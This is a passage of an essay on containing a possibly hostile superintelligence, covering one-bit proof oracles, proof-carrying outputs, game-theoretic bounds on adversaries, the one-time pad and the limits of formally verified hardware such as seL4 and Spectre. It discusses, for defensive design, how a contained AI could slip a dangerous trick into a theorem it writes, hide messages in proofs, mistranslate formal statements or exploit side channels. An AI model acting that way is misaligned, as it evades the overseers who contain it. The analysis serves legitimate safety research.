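Anyone can read the manuscripts, so OpenAI didn't run the model as a provability oracle. The release is therefore evidence about usefulness, not safety. To apply it to Bob's claim, we have to ask how much of that usefulness would remain if the model had returned only a single bit for each result.

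For some results, a one-bit answer saying whether a theorem is true would deliver part of the value. One manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose nontrivial zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis places all of these zeros at real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, which implies that the number of primes below $x$ differs from its predicted value by at most roughly $x^{7/8}$. Leech and colleagues call the result unprecedented if true, and note that many other theorems no longer depend on an unproved assumption. These consequences need only the theorem to be true, so one bit would deliver them. It wouldn't deliver the 199-page argument, which contains a new technique that mathematicians could use elsewhere.

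For other results, most of the value is in the method. On 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is roughly the claim that every algorithm for a standard type of SAT problem takes exponentially long on the hardest cases. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* mentions implications for computational biology and database management. If the disproof is right, programmers could learn from a single bit that much faster algorithms exist, but they would still have to find one.

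Even a full manuscript doesn't always give people the method. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. If nobody can follow a proof, knowing only that a checker accepted it is nearly as useful as having the text.

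So "useless" is too strong by any ordinary standard. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that AI mathematics could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering, although that is still a hope. Leech and colleagues rate the practical value of the zeta result as "none", because the algorithms it improves already have fast versions. None of this meets Bob's standard, and his prediction that some fields would leap ahead while the world stayed in danger looks reasonable so far.

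Software verification is a better challenge to Bob, because people do know which theorems they want in that field. They could write an operating system and a specification, then ask the oracle only whether the system meets the specification. If it answered 1, they would have software that was harder for other AIs to break into, which is closer to what Bob is asking for. But the oracle would be awkward to use, because if it answered 0, the programmers wouldn't know where the bug was. They also couldn't let the AI fix the program, because a program is a long message.

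### Who chooses the theorem

Alice tries one last time to get more out of the oracle by letting it suggest theorems. It might, for example, show MIRI the form of a tiling agent, an AI that builds successors with the same goals as its own. Bob now worries that the AI would include a hidden trick that lets it take over.

His objection holds even if every theorem is true. If people choose the statement, the AI decides at most whether to prove it, but if the AI writes a 1,000-byte statement, it can choose any provable statement of that length. An output of 1 from the checker guarantees only that the statement follows from the axioms, so a correct theorem about an AI design can leave out the property that makes the design dangerous.

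It isn't clear whether people posed all the questions answered by the 2026 results. Some certainly came from people. In August, for instance, OpenAI announced in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that a model had resolved problems 146 and 180 on the list of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The origin of the questions in the October release is less certain. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model sets some of its own problems. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this.

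If the AI translates the theorem into formal language, it may also prove something other than what people asked. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements match the original problems. The formal statement of the zeta result is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so a person can check it. But a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for an earlier OpenAI result, on the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen told Hindustan Times that the code probably contains a correct solution, just not the one in the paper. In Alice's final design, people would therefore have to write the formal statement themselves, or at least understand every line of it.

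### Answers that carry their own proof

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a kind of output between a single bit and free text, called proof-carrying output. An authority publishes a rule $\varphi$. The AI receives an input $x$ and returns an answer $y$ with a proof that $\varphi(x,y)=1$, meaning that the answer complies with the rule. An independent program checks the proof. Before anyone acts on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the question, answer and proof on a ledger that allows additions but no changes. The user reveals the proof only in an audit. Avni and colleagues have built working examples for computing tax, checking whether a self-driving car complies with its rules, and making recommendations transparent.

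This scheme lets people have longer answers without necessarily giving the AI more freedom. Let $N(x)$ be the number of answers that satisfy the rule for input $x$. If the AI gives an answer, it has at most $\log_2 N(x)$ bits of choice, however long the answer is. A tax bill might take 30 bits to write down, but if the rule allows only one amount, then $N(x)=1$ and the AI has no choice. If a rule for recommending films allows 64 of the 1,000 in a catalogue, the AI has 6 bits of choice. It could still decline to answer, or hide a message in the proof for whoever reads it during an audit.

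So the number of bits in the output isn't the best measure of the trade-off between usefulness and safety. Even a long answer leaves a hostile AI little choice over what to say if the rule almost completely determines it, though the answer can still do damage if the rule itself is wrong. Such a scheme is therefore most useful when people know exactly what counts as a right answer but finding it takes a lot of work.

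Avni and colleagues state that their scheme handles only rules that belong to one of two limited classes of formal statement. They also state that the proof doesn't show that the inputs are authentic or that the rule is the one people should have wanted, and that the scheme excludes free-form prose, such as a chatbot's medical or political advice.

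## Whether an opponent can be bounded without listing its moves

A defender can sometimes prove something about every move an opponent could make without listing the moves. Similarly, a published rule can limit an AI's answers without anyone listing the answers it forbids. A common argument against closed containment is that nobody can defend against a superintelligence because nobody can list everything it might do. The premise has good support in decision theory, AI research and game theory, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a defender may not need the list.

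### Small worlds and large ones

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage set out the axioms behind much of modern decision theory. A person who satisfies them acts as if they had assigned a probability to every possible state of the world and a value to every outcome, then chosen the act with the highest expected value. This approach requires a complete list of states before the person acts. *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), an essay by Savage's son, quotes the proverbs Savage used to describe his approach and its opposite, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it."

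According to Binmore's *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (2007), Savage firmly held that the theory was valid only in what he called a small world, where it is always feasible to look before you leap. In a large world, there are some bridges you can't cross until you come to them. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) distinguishes the two by what we know. We know the full structure of our situation in a small world, but fail to anticipate some things that might matter in a large one.

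A solved game fits either description of a small world, since a strategy in the technical sense specifies every move in advance. Chess is harder to classify because we know its structure completely, but nobody can look far enough ahead to plan a reply to every possible move.

A father's advice in a story by Damon Runyon, later the musical *Guys and Dolls*, shows how listing an opponent's moves can go wrong. One day, he tells his son, a man will produce a new pack of cards with the seal unbroken and offer to bet that the jack of spades will jump out and squirt cider in the son's ear. The father says to refuse, because the son will surely get an earful of cider. If the son considers only the 52 cards, none of which can squirt anything, an even bet of $10 looks like a free $10. That reasoning is correct for the cards alone, but a stranger who offers such a bet has probably arranged something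 that the son's list leaves out, and the offer is the best evidence of it.

Savage's axioms concern a person choosing under uncertainty, who may have no opponent. Someone planning a picnic can usually leave out a possibility safely, because nobody chooses the weather to exploit gaps in the plan. The man with the cards looks for such gaps, and a hostile superintelligence would too.

### The boat that might have no oars

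John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, met a similar difficulty when he tried to give a computer common sense. He wanted a program that stored its knowledge as sentences of logic and deduced what to do from them. But as *Circumscription* explains, a program planning to cross a river in a rowing boat has to know that the boat has oars and rowlocks, that none of them is broken and that they fit each other. With enough such conditions, the rule for using a boat becomes almost impossible to apply, and anybody can still think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

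His other example is the puzzle *Missionaries and Cannibals*. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and if the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals eat them. Between crossings, the near bank holds zero to three missionaries and zero to three cannibals, and the boat is on one side or the other. That gives at most $4 \times 4 \times 2 = 32$ arrangements, few enough to list on one sheet of paper. But the wording doesn't rule out a bridge half a mile upstream. Solvers are expected to assume there isn't one, although people at a real river would ask about a bridge first.

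McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, is a formal way of assuming that the only objects with a given property are those a program can show to have it. If the facts include no bridge or broken oar, the program assumes there are none. McCarthy says the results are conjectures, because they depend on the stated facts being all the relevant ones. A program can act on such a conjecture at once or, more cautiously, first look for facts that might upset the plan.

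Unlike theorems in ordinary logic, conclusions of this kind may no longer follow once somebody adds a fact. A containment proof involves both kinds of reasoning. Its theorem will always follow from the world model, but the claim that the model leaves out nothing relevant is a conjecture of McCarthy's kind. If somebody finds a bridge upstream, the theorem remains true, but people no longer have reason to think it describes this river.

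### Players who don't know all the moves

Standard game theory assumes that the players know which moves exist. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) drops that assumption. It mentions a country at war that has never heard of a technology its enemy has, and shady companies that count on customers not knowing they can complain.

The first worked example has two players, A and B. A can play *down*, which ends the game with 1 point each, or *across*, which gives B the choice. If B also plays *across*, A gets 0 and B gets 2. If B plays *down*, A gets more than 1 and B gets at least 2. If both know the full game, they can therefore settle on A playing *across* and B playing *down*, since neither would gain by changing. Now suppose A doesn't know that B can play *down*. A expects *across* to end in 0 and rationally takes the 1 point, reasoning correctly from a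 game tree that is missing one of B's moves.

In this example A only misses a gain, but a small change makes the hidden move dangerous. Suppose *across* is worth 2 to A after the one reply A knows about, and −10 after a reply A has never thought of. If A uses backward induction on the tree it can see, it will now choose *across*, and an opponent who knows the other reply can play it and leave A with −10.

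Halpern and Rêgo represent such a situation with a set of games, made up of the game as the modeller sees it and the games the players believe they might be playing. They prove that every such set of games has an equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply within the game that player believes in. Such an equilibrium doesn't protect an unaware player, since A's mistake above can be part of one. The approach also needs a modeller who knows the whole game, and people guarding a superintelligence would have no such modeller.

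A player can, however, suspect that moves exist without knowing what they are. Halpern and Rêgo represent this by adding a "virtual" move to the player's picture of the game, along with an estimate of where it would lead. They compare this to a chess program that searches to a certain depth and then scores the resulting position. A country that suspects its enemy has some unknown weapon can reason this way and may decide to seek peace.

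In the altered example, suppose A gives the hidden reply probability $p$ and estimates its cost correctly. Playing *across* is worth more than the safe 1 point only if

$$2(1-p) - 10p > 1,$$

that is, if $p$ is below one twelfth. At one in three, Yudkowsky's minimum for the chance that a superintelligence has strategies we can't foresee, *across* is worth −2 and A should stay with the safe move.

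A can make this calculation without identifying the hidden move, but A does need to know how much harm the move could do. The figure of −10 was arbitrary, and someone who had missed the move would usually have no good way to estimate it. If A could prove that no reply, known or unknown, leaves A with less than 1 point, the probability $p$ would no longer matter. Some games allow such a proof.

### Twelve pairs on a five-by-five board

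Consider tic-tac-toe on a board five squares wide and five high, where a player needs a complete row, column or diagonal of five to win. A cell can be empty or hold either player's mark, so there are up to $3^{25}$ ways to fill the board, or about 847 billion. Many of these can't arise in play, but the game is still far too large to work through on paper. The defender needs only this diagram:

```
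 11 |  1 |  8 |  1 | 12
----+----+----+----+----
  6 |  2 |  2 |  9 | 10
----+----+----+----+----
  3 |  7 |  * |  9 |  3
----+----+----+----+----
  6 |  7 |  4 |  4 | 10
----+----+----+----+----
 12 |  5 |  8 |  5 | 11
```

Each number from 1 to 12 appears twice. Whenever the attacker takes a numbered cell, the defender takes the other cell with the same number. If the attacker takes the centre, or the defender already holds the matching cell, the defender plays anywhere.

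The defender can't lose this way because each of the twelve lines contains both cells of some pair. The five rows contain pairs 1 to 5, from top to bottom, and the five columns contain pairs 6 to 10, from left to right. The diagonal that starts at the top left contains both 11s, and the other diagonal contains both 12s. After each of the defender's replies, every pair that contains an attacker's mark also contains a defender's mark, so the attacker never gets both cells of a pair and can't complete a line.

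The defender sometimes gets an extra move to play anywhere, and it does no harm. If the defender plays it on a 7, for example, they hold half of that pair early. If the defender moves first, the centre is a convenient place to play.

So checking twelve lines covers every sequence of moves the attacker could make, even if the attacker is a superintelligence. The argument resembles the invariant for the gate, but it doesn't require us to work out any positions, whereas for the gate we had to fill in the response to every input.

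*Solving Maker-Breaker Games on 5-uniform hypergraphs is PSPACE-complete* (2025) calls a set of pairs like this a complete pairing. In the games it studies, Maker tries to claim every cell of some winning set, and Breaker only tries to prevent that. Breaker wins any such game that has a complete pairing.

Many games have no pairing strategy. Two different lines on a tic-tac-toe board share at most one cell, so a pair can guard only one line, and the board needs at least two cells for each line. The five-by-five board has 12 lines, which need 24 of its 25 cells. The ordinary three-by-three board has eight lines, which would need 16 cells, but it has only nine. A good player still draws on the smaller board, but only by looking ahead or remembering the results of somebody else's search, so the larger board is easier to defend.

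A four-by-four board has ten lines and only sixteen cells, so it also lacks a complete pairing. *Set Matching* (Uiterwijk, 2017) describes a method that uses fewer cells. The defender guards linked groups of lines and has an answer to each possible first move within a group. The best arrangements need only 1.14 cells per line. The method directly proves that four-in-a-row on an empty four-by-four board is a draw.

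Pairings also work on boards without edges. Alfred Hales and Robert Jewett showed that the second player can draw nine-in-a-row on an infinite grid with a pairing strategy, as *Almost optimal pairing strategy for Tic-Tac-Toe with numerous directions* (2010) recounts. Nobody could list the positions of that game even in principle. A short count shows that pairings can't do much better than nine. If $m$ in a row wins, then a large region of $N$ cells contains about $N/m$ separate stretches of length $m$ in each of the four directions. Each stretch needs a pair of its own, so the pairs use about

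$$4 \times 2 \times \frac{N}{m} = \frac{8N}{m}$$

cells. There are only $N$, so $m$ has to be at least 8. For five-in-a-row, the game in the Austin tournament, no pairing strategy can exist on an infinite board.

The 2010 paper proves that pairings come close to this limit when lines can run in many more directions. *Thresholds for Tic-Tac-Toe on Finite Affine Spaces* (2026) covers boards whose points form a space with any number of dimensions. On these boards, the second player's strategy begins by pairing each point with its mirror image or with the point a fixed step away, so one short rule replaces a separate diagram for each board.

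Somebody has to notice that a game has a structure like this, and there is no quick general way to tell who wins a game that lacks one. The 2025 paper proves that deciding the winner of a Maker-Breaker game is PSPACE-complete, even when each winning set has five cells, so the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the input. The pairing on the five-by-five board is therefore no reason to expect an equally short proof for an arbitrary contest.

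### An angel on an infinite board

A pairing lets the defender answer each move separately. A defender may also survive by being fast enough, whatever the opponent does with each turn. *The Angel Problem* (Conway, 1996) describes such a game on an infinite chessboard. On each turn the devil eats one square, anywhere on the board, and the angel can never land there again. An angel of power $p$ then flies to any uneaten square within $p$ king's moves, and it can pass over eaten squares on the way. The devil wins if the angel has nowhere to land, and the angel wins if it can keep moving forever.

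*Transfinite game values in infinite games* (2021) points out that an angel of power $p$ has at most $(2p+1)^2$ squares to choose from, or 25 for power 2. The devil can choose from infinitely many, and play may never end, so Zermelo's theorem for finite games doesn't apply. But *The Angel of power 2 wins* (Máthé, 2007) notes that a simple argument still shows that, for each power, one side has a winning strategy. As in chess, the rules settle the outcome of perfect play, and the difficulty is finding out what that outcome is.

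Elwyn Berlekamp had shown that the devil catches an angel of power 1, which moves like a chess king, on any board of at least 32 by 33 squares. Nobody knew who would win at higher powers. Conway believed that a powerful enough angel would escape, and offered $100 for a proof of that and $1,000 for a proof that the devil could trap an angel of any power.

The problem was hard partly because sensible plans for the angel fail. Most people suggested scoring each position by its eaten squares and having the angel make the move with the best score. If the score depends mainly on nearby squares, the devil builds an enormous horseshoe-shaped trap far to the north, then eats squares just south of the angel until it flees into the trap. If distant squares count for more, the devil builds a smaller horseshoe and frightens the angel from far away. A friend of Conway's devised a score that detected horseshoes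 of every size and steered the angel away from them. Conway beat it by using a small horseshoe to drive the angel into a trap of another shape.

An angel that must move north on every turn also loses, even if it can fly 1,000 squares at a time. These failures resemble the repairs to KataGo, which dealt with the known attacks but not others, because in both cases the defender had guarded against traps that somebody had already imagined.

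In 2006, several people solved the problem at almost the same time. *Playing Games with Algorithms* counts four independent proofs that a sufficiently strong angel escapes. Those by Máthé and Kloster show that power 2 is enough.

Máthé first considers a weaker, "nice" devil, which never eats a square that the angel has visited or could have flown to on an earlier turn. He shows that if any devil could trap the angel, a nice one could confine it to a bounded part of the board. An angel that can get arbitrarily far from its starting point against every nice devil can therefore escape all devils.

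The angel then treats eaten squares as walls and runs with its left hand on the wall, as a person might to get out of a maze. Máthé lets the devil eat the whole left half of the board before play begins, so that the angel has a wall to follow from the start. The angel begins beside this wall, facing north.

For an angel of power 11 or more, counting the sides of squares is enough. In $t$ turns the angel passes at least $tp$ of them. The devil has eaten at most $t$ new squares, which have at most $4t$ sides altogether, so at least $tp - 4t$ of the sides belong to the original wall. The angel passes those only while going north. Detours around the new squares can bring it back south by at most $t$, so after $t$ turns it is at least

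$$(tp - 4t) - t = t(p-5)$$

squares north of where it started. An angel of power 11 is at least 60 squares north after ten turns, whichever squares the devil has eaten.

An angel of power 2 requires a more careful count. A connected group of $n$ squares has at most $2n + 2$ outer sides, because neighbouring squares hide the sides between them. A long wall therefore grows by only about two sides per turn, while the angel can run past at least two, so the devil can't build quickly enough to turn it back.

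The proof relies on the devil eating no more than one square per turn, regardless of where it might eat next or how clever it is. This premise covers every shape of trap, including those nobody has thought of, without a separate case for horseshoes.

As a model of containment, though, the game could be read in two ways. If the angel is the defender, it shows that a defence can hold against an opponent with infinitely many options. If the angel is the prisoner, it shows that a guard who can block any square on the board may still fail to hold a prisoner who moves two squares at a time. The same guard can hold a prisoner who moves one square at a time, so slightly underestimating the prisoner's speed can turn certain success into certain failure.

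### A cipher for one letter

The angel and the attacker on the five-by-five board are both players in logical games. Cryptography has a bound of the same type, which governments have used in real conflicts. Claude Shannon worked out its theory in a secret 1945 report that grew out of his wartime work on ciphers. In the published version, *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, he allows the enemy unlimited time and manpower. He also assumes that the enemy knows how the cipher works and lacks only the key, the secret setting chosen for a particular message.

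Shannon says that a cipher has perfect secrecy if intercepting the enciphered message, or cryptogram, leaves the enemy's probabilities for what it says exactly as they were. A one-letter message is enough to show that this is possible. Number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, and let the sender choose a key $k$ from 0 to 25, each with probability 1/26. To encipher the letter $m$, the sender adds the key and goes round to the start of the alphabet after Z:

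$$e = m + k \pmod{26}.$$

For any letter $m$ and any cryptogram $e$, exactly one key turns the first into the second. So $P(e \mid m) = 1/26$ for every $m$, and the overall probability $P(e)$ is also 1/26. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(m \mid e) = \frac{P(m)\,P(e \mid m)}{P(e)} = \frac{P(m) \times 1/26}{1/26} = P(m).$$

Suppose the message is Y for yes or N for no, and the enemy thinks yes is 70 percent likely. The enemy intercepts the letter Q. If the message was N, the key was 3, and if it was Y, the key was 18. Those keys were equally likely, so the enemy still thinks yes is 70 percent likely.

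An attack must turn the intercepted letter into a guess. There are $26^{26}$ ways to assign a guess to each possible letter, or about $6 \times 10^{36}$, and more if the enemy also chooses guesses at random. The proof covers all of them without examining them individually. Extra intelligence can't help because the cryptogram contains no information about the message.

For a longer message, the sender needs a fresh random number for every letter. The two sides traditionally kept these numbers on matching pads of paper and destroyed each page after use, hence the name one-time pad. Virtual Labs' *Vernam Cipher and Perfect secrecy* lists the conditions:

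1. The key is at least as long as the message.
2. The key is truly random.
3. Nobody uses any part of the key twice.
4. The sender and receiver share the key securely.

Shannon proved that any cipher with perfect secrecy must have at least as many possible keys as there are possible messages, so needing this much key isn't a weakness of this particular design.

He also showed what happens when the same key is used for every letter. He took his message from a random place in a book, starting partway through the word "increases", so it began "creases to". The cipher is perfect for one letter, because the enemy learns nothing new from it. After three letters, four decipherments are fairly probable. After four letters two are left, and after five only the right one.

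### How the Soviet Union lost the guarantee

Reusing a pad page is fatal for a reason that the one-letter cipher makes plain. Suppose the sender enciphers two messages, $m_1$ and $m_2$, with the same key. An enemy who subtracts one cryptogram from the other gets

$$e_1 - e_2 = (m_1 + k) - (m_2 + k) = m_1 - m_2 \pmod{26},$$

and the key has disappeared. If the first message is N and the second is Y, with key 3 for both, the enemy sees Q and B. The difference is 15. If each message must be Y or N, only N followed by Y gives that difference, so the enemy has read both messages without finding the key.

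During the Second World War, Soviet spies and diplomats abroad turned their telegrams into numbers with a codebook, then added numbers from one-time pads. The United States had been collecting copies of the telegrams since 1939, but thought the system unbreakable and did not seriously try to break it until February 1943. According to Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*, the Soviet company that made the pads for the KGB, the main Soviet spy agency, produced about 35,000 pages of duplicate key under pressure from the German advance on Moscow. It sent the duplicates to users who were far apart to limit the damage.

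Lieutenant Richard Hallock found the first signs of reuse in October 1943, but the work was still slow. Hatch (2022) stresses that using a page twice didn't guarantee that anyone could read the messages, and that the analysts had to invent new statistical methods. They also had to reconstruct the underlying codebook. In December 1946 Meredith Gardner deciphered a two-year-old telegram that listed leading scientists working on the atomic bomb. The project, later codenamed Venona, ran until 1980, and its analysts read about 3,000 messages, most of them only in part.

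Analysts could read more messages when more key pages had been reused. The National Security Agency's *Venona Story* reports that they could read 1.8 percent of KGB messages from New York to Moscow for 1942, 15 percent for 1943 and 49 percent for 1944. Very few key pages for 1942 had duplicates, and later years had more, although the 1942 messages also used a more difficult codebook. In the published translations, "unrecoverable" marks passages that no codebreaker could ever solve because the Soviet Union had used its key properly. The theorem therefore held wherever the Soviet Union met its conditions, sometimes for only part of a telegram.

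The definition of perfect secrecy covers only a single message encrypted once, according to lecture notes from Boston University, and doesn't address what happens when someone reuses the key. Venona therefore didn't refute the proof, because the factory's mistake had put the telegrams outside the proof's scope. The people who wrote and enciphered the telegrams had no way to tell.

### What the proofs say about the opponent

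People therefore don't always have to enumerate an option space before they can defend it. Yudkowsky doesn't claim otherwise, because he calls a domain rich only if known laws also fail to rule things out. His example from chemistry is a bound without a list, since nobody has to try every reagent to know that none of them turns lead into gold.

But each of these bounds covers only a stated set of actions. On the five-by-five board, the attacker marks one empty cell per turn. If the attacker could mark two, they could take both 1s at once and the diagram would be useless. The proof that the angel escapes assumes that the devil eats one square per turn. If the devil could eat two, the side-counting argument for an angel of power 2 would no longer work. In Shannon's proof, the enemy may do anything with the cryptogram but has no other evidence.

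Shannon noticed one gap of this kind. An enemy who intercepts a cryptogram learns at least that somebody sent a message. He could close this gap only because he had thought of it. He suggested including "no message" among the possible messages and enciphering it like any other, so that the enemy would intercept a cryptogram whether or not there was a real message.

Other gaps had nothing to do with ciphers. In 1945 Elizabeth Bentley, who had carried material for the KGB for years, went to the FBI and named government employees who were passing it documents. Even if the Soviet Union had used its one-time pads perfectly, they could not have prevented that. The KGB learned about Venona without breaking any American cipher, because its agent Bill Weisband worked in the same building as the codebreakers.

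A defender who relies on such a bound must check whether one general statement is true, such as "the devil eats at most one square per turn" or "the enemy sees nothing but the cryptogram". This can be easier to defend than a list of moves, because the defender can never be sure a list is complete, while something definite, such as a law of chemistry or a locked room, may enforce the general statement. If the statement is false, though, the whole guarantee fails at once, and nothing in the proof reveals the failure.

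The corresponding statement for the gate is that the AI can affect the outside world only by submitting messages and asking for their release. People who think containment can work and people who think it can't may agree on every line of the proof but disagree about whether this statement is true.

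## Whether a proof covers the device that is actually built

Suppose an engineer builds the gate as a circuit board in a box and gives us the proof about its table. We want to know whether the board behaves as the table specifies, and whether it does anything else that an AI could use. Since 2024, several researchers have argued publicly about how much a proof can establish about a physical device. Engineers have also built enough formally verified systems (those with a machine-checked proof that the design meets its specification) for us to see where such systems go wrong.

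### Proofs about symbols

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that our models and measurements of the physical world are too rough to turn proofs into strong guarantees about it. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software wouldn't fail because of flaws in its own design. The proof didn't cover the landing itself, or what would happen if a transistor in the computer broke. About half of Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the risk on these missions to faulty software. On these figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50 percent to about 40.

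Living things are much harder to model. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesisers to make nothing without a proof of safety. Dickson points out that perhaps the most advanced cell simulation of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to cause harm. Even with a perfect simulator, somebody would have to measure the body first. Google scientists spent years mapping one millionth of a human brain, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that level of detail would fill more than a million petabytes.

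A commenter objected that Dickson was attacking the most ambitious version of the idea, since proving that a synthesiser can't make any pathogen on a fixed list doesn't require a simulated human. That is a fair reply, but the narrower proof doesn't cover pathogens that aren't on the list.

Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that the machine they receive matches the one described in the proof. The manufacturer might have used a faulty part or added a hidden one. Anybody can check a proof on their own computer, but checking the machine means taking it apart, which may create new security problems. He concludes that guarantees about physical systems would need intensive and continuous inspection.

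### Moving the difficulty

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs, distinguishes four levels. For our gate, they are the property we want (no unapproved message gets out), the specification (the table), the implementation (the circuit), and what physically happens in the room. Every step between levels can go wrong.

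He thinks the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) has moved the problem "around a bit" without solving it, because whoever accepts the proof still has to be convinced that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent that effort asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen. He says the function of about 40 percent of human RNA is unknown, so proving that DNA synthesis is safe would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

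Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods. But in the comments on Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), he says he turned down an offer to co-author the guaranteed safe AI paper because he disagreed with many of its central claims.

A proof that rests on assumptions can still be useful if those assumptions are fewer and simpler than the ones people started with. For example, "this box has no radio" is easier to investigate than "this box is safe".

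### Known physics as the rules

Omohundro replies to Dickson that engineers don't have to verify existing systems, because they can design new ones so that proofs are possible. He also rejects the claim that physics has no complete set of rules. The Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity cover everything in ordinary experience. Together they should hold up to energies of about $10^{11}$ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves fewer than 10. Omohundro says that every engineering discipline also has precise, higher-level models of its own domain.

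Other commenters disputed how much this helps an engineer. One said that a highly educated person who knew only quantum field theory could not predict how water freezes under pressure, or the unusual forms of ice it turns into. In practice, people connect one level of description to the next with approximations chosen for the job, and check them by experiment. Another replied that physicists usually know what each approximation leaves out and why they can ignore it. I think both are right. Known laws can rule things out, but we can't use them to work out what is on a particular circuit board.

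Omohundro himself points out that mechanical engineers can predict how a steel beam will bend, but an adversary who tampers with the beam's manufacture can make it fail in ways the usual model leaves out. He therefore wants formal models to include the ways an attacker could undermine their assumptions. Somebody still has to think of those ways or find a general statement that covers them.

### Rough models that are still true

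Nora Ammann, who now directs the British programme described earlier, replied to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She agrees that the guarantees are about a model, and that no model matches the world perfectly. But a model can be true without being exact. One that specifies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees is correct at 20 and at 49. A proof that a chip works at every temperature below 50 then covers the chip, even though nobody knows exactly how warm it will be.

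She calls such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows everything the real system can do and perhaps some things it can't. The proof has to cover the extra possibilities, which makes it harder but not less trustworthy. This also answers part of Dickson's point about measurement, because proving a bound on a quantity doesn't require knowing its exact starting value.

Bounds can become too loose to be useful, however. Omohundro gives a simple example. Suppose we know only that $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and want to bound $x - x$. If we treat the two terms separately, the smallest result is $0 - 1$ and the largest is $1 - 0$, so

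$$x \in [0,1] \quad\Rightarrow\quad x - x \in [-1, 1].$$

The true answer is always 0. The bound is correct, but it would be useless if we needed to show that the result never falls to −0.5. Tracking how quantities depend on each other can tighten it. But a large language model performs an enormous number of such operations, and one commenter expected the errors to grow until the bounds ruled out nothing. Omohundro accepted that bounding such networks might not be fruitful, and wants the AI to write a simpler program that comes with a proof. The commenter replied that such programs would be hopelessly uncompetitive if every dangerous application had to use them.

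Ammann cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind as evidence that a simple model can be enough. Its makers trained it in a simulation, where the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to represent. They approximated the rubber with three extra springs, and the robot learned to beat most people. But she notes that the approximation had no certified limit on its error, so the robot is an example of successful modelling rather than proof.

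She would therefore monitor the running system, as her programme now plans to, and switch to a cautious backup when the system departs from the model's predictions. The proof can then cover a shorter period. For example, a drone might have an advanced controller and a simple one that can only land. Before each manoeuvre, the verifier checks that the simple controller could still land the drone from wherever it ends up, so nobody has to prove that the whole flight is safe.

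This works well when errors show up early and the backup can undo them. A temperature monitor would not have detected that the evolved circuit was picking up radio signals, and a backup controller cannot retrieve a message that has already left the box.

Ammann argues that the approach deserves serious investment, though she doesn't claim it is certain to succeed. In her view, a proved limit on the chance of a failure, such as 1 percent, is valuable, and the other approaches to AI safety all depend on assumptions about the world too, and usually leave them unstated.

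### An operating-system core with a proof

The best-known verified system is seL4, which controls what every other program on the machine can reach. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code behave as an abstract specification requires. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of code. It took about 11 person-years, and the team spent another 9 on tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Testing and automatic analysis had found 16 faults in the C code before the proof, and the proof effort found another 144.

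The team listed what it assumed to be correct: the compiler that turns C into machine instructions, about 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code, the handling of certain caches, and the hardware. This list is useful because others can work on shortening it. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein largely removed the compiler from the list by checking the machine code against the meaning of the C code.

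That left the hardware, and in January 2018 researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, two kinds of attack that exploit how modern processors save time. A processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the abandoned work leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory. A program can detect these traces by timing its own requests for data, and can sometimes use them to work out another program's secrets.

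Spectre uses a side channel, a physical effect of a device, such as timing or radio emission, that carries information the device's design ignores. The seL4 team had proved in 2013 that its system can stop information passing between programs, but the proof explicitly excluded timing, and its model of the machine had no clock. So Spectre didn't contradict the theorem, but anyone who took the theorem to mean that secrets were safe on a real processor was mistaken.

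The developers added protections against some of the attacks. Qian Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Time Protection*, then extended seL4 to separate or reset the hardware that programs share, which closed many timing channels. On some processors, other channels stayed open because software had no way to clear everything the hardware had stored. The people who wrote the proof couldn't fix this on their own, because chip makers would have to change their designs and say more precisely what the chips do.

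### Testers inside a helicopter

The HACMS programme, which began in 2012, tested how well seL4 and similar components resist attackers. Kathleen Fisher, John Launchbury and Raymond Richards describe it in *The HACMS Program* (2017). At the start, a team of professional attackers could take over the programme's small quadcopter. Engineers then rebuilt its software with verified components and programming languages that rule out common kinds of mistake. The attackers had six weeks with the new source code and didn't find a way in.

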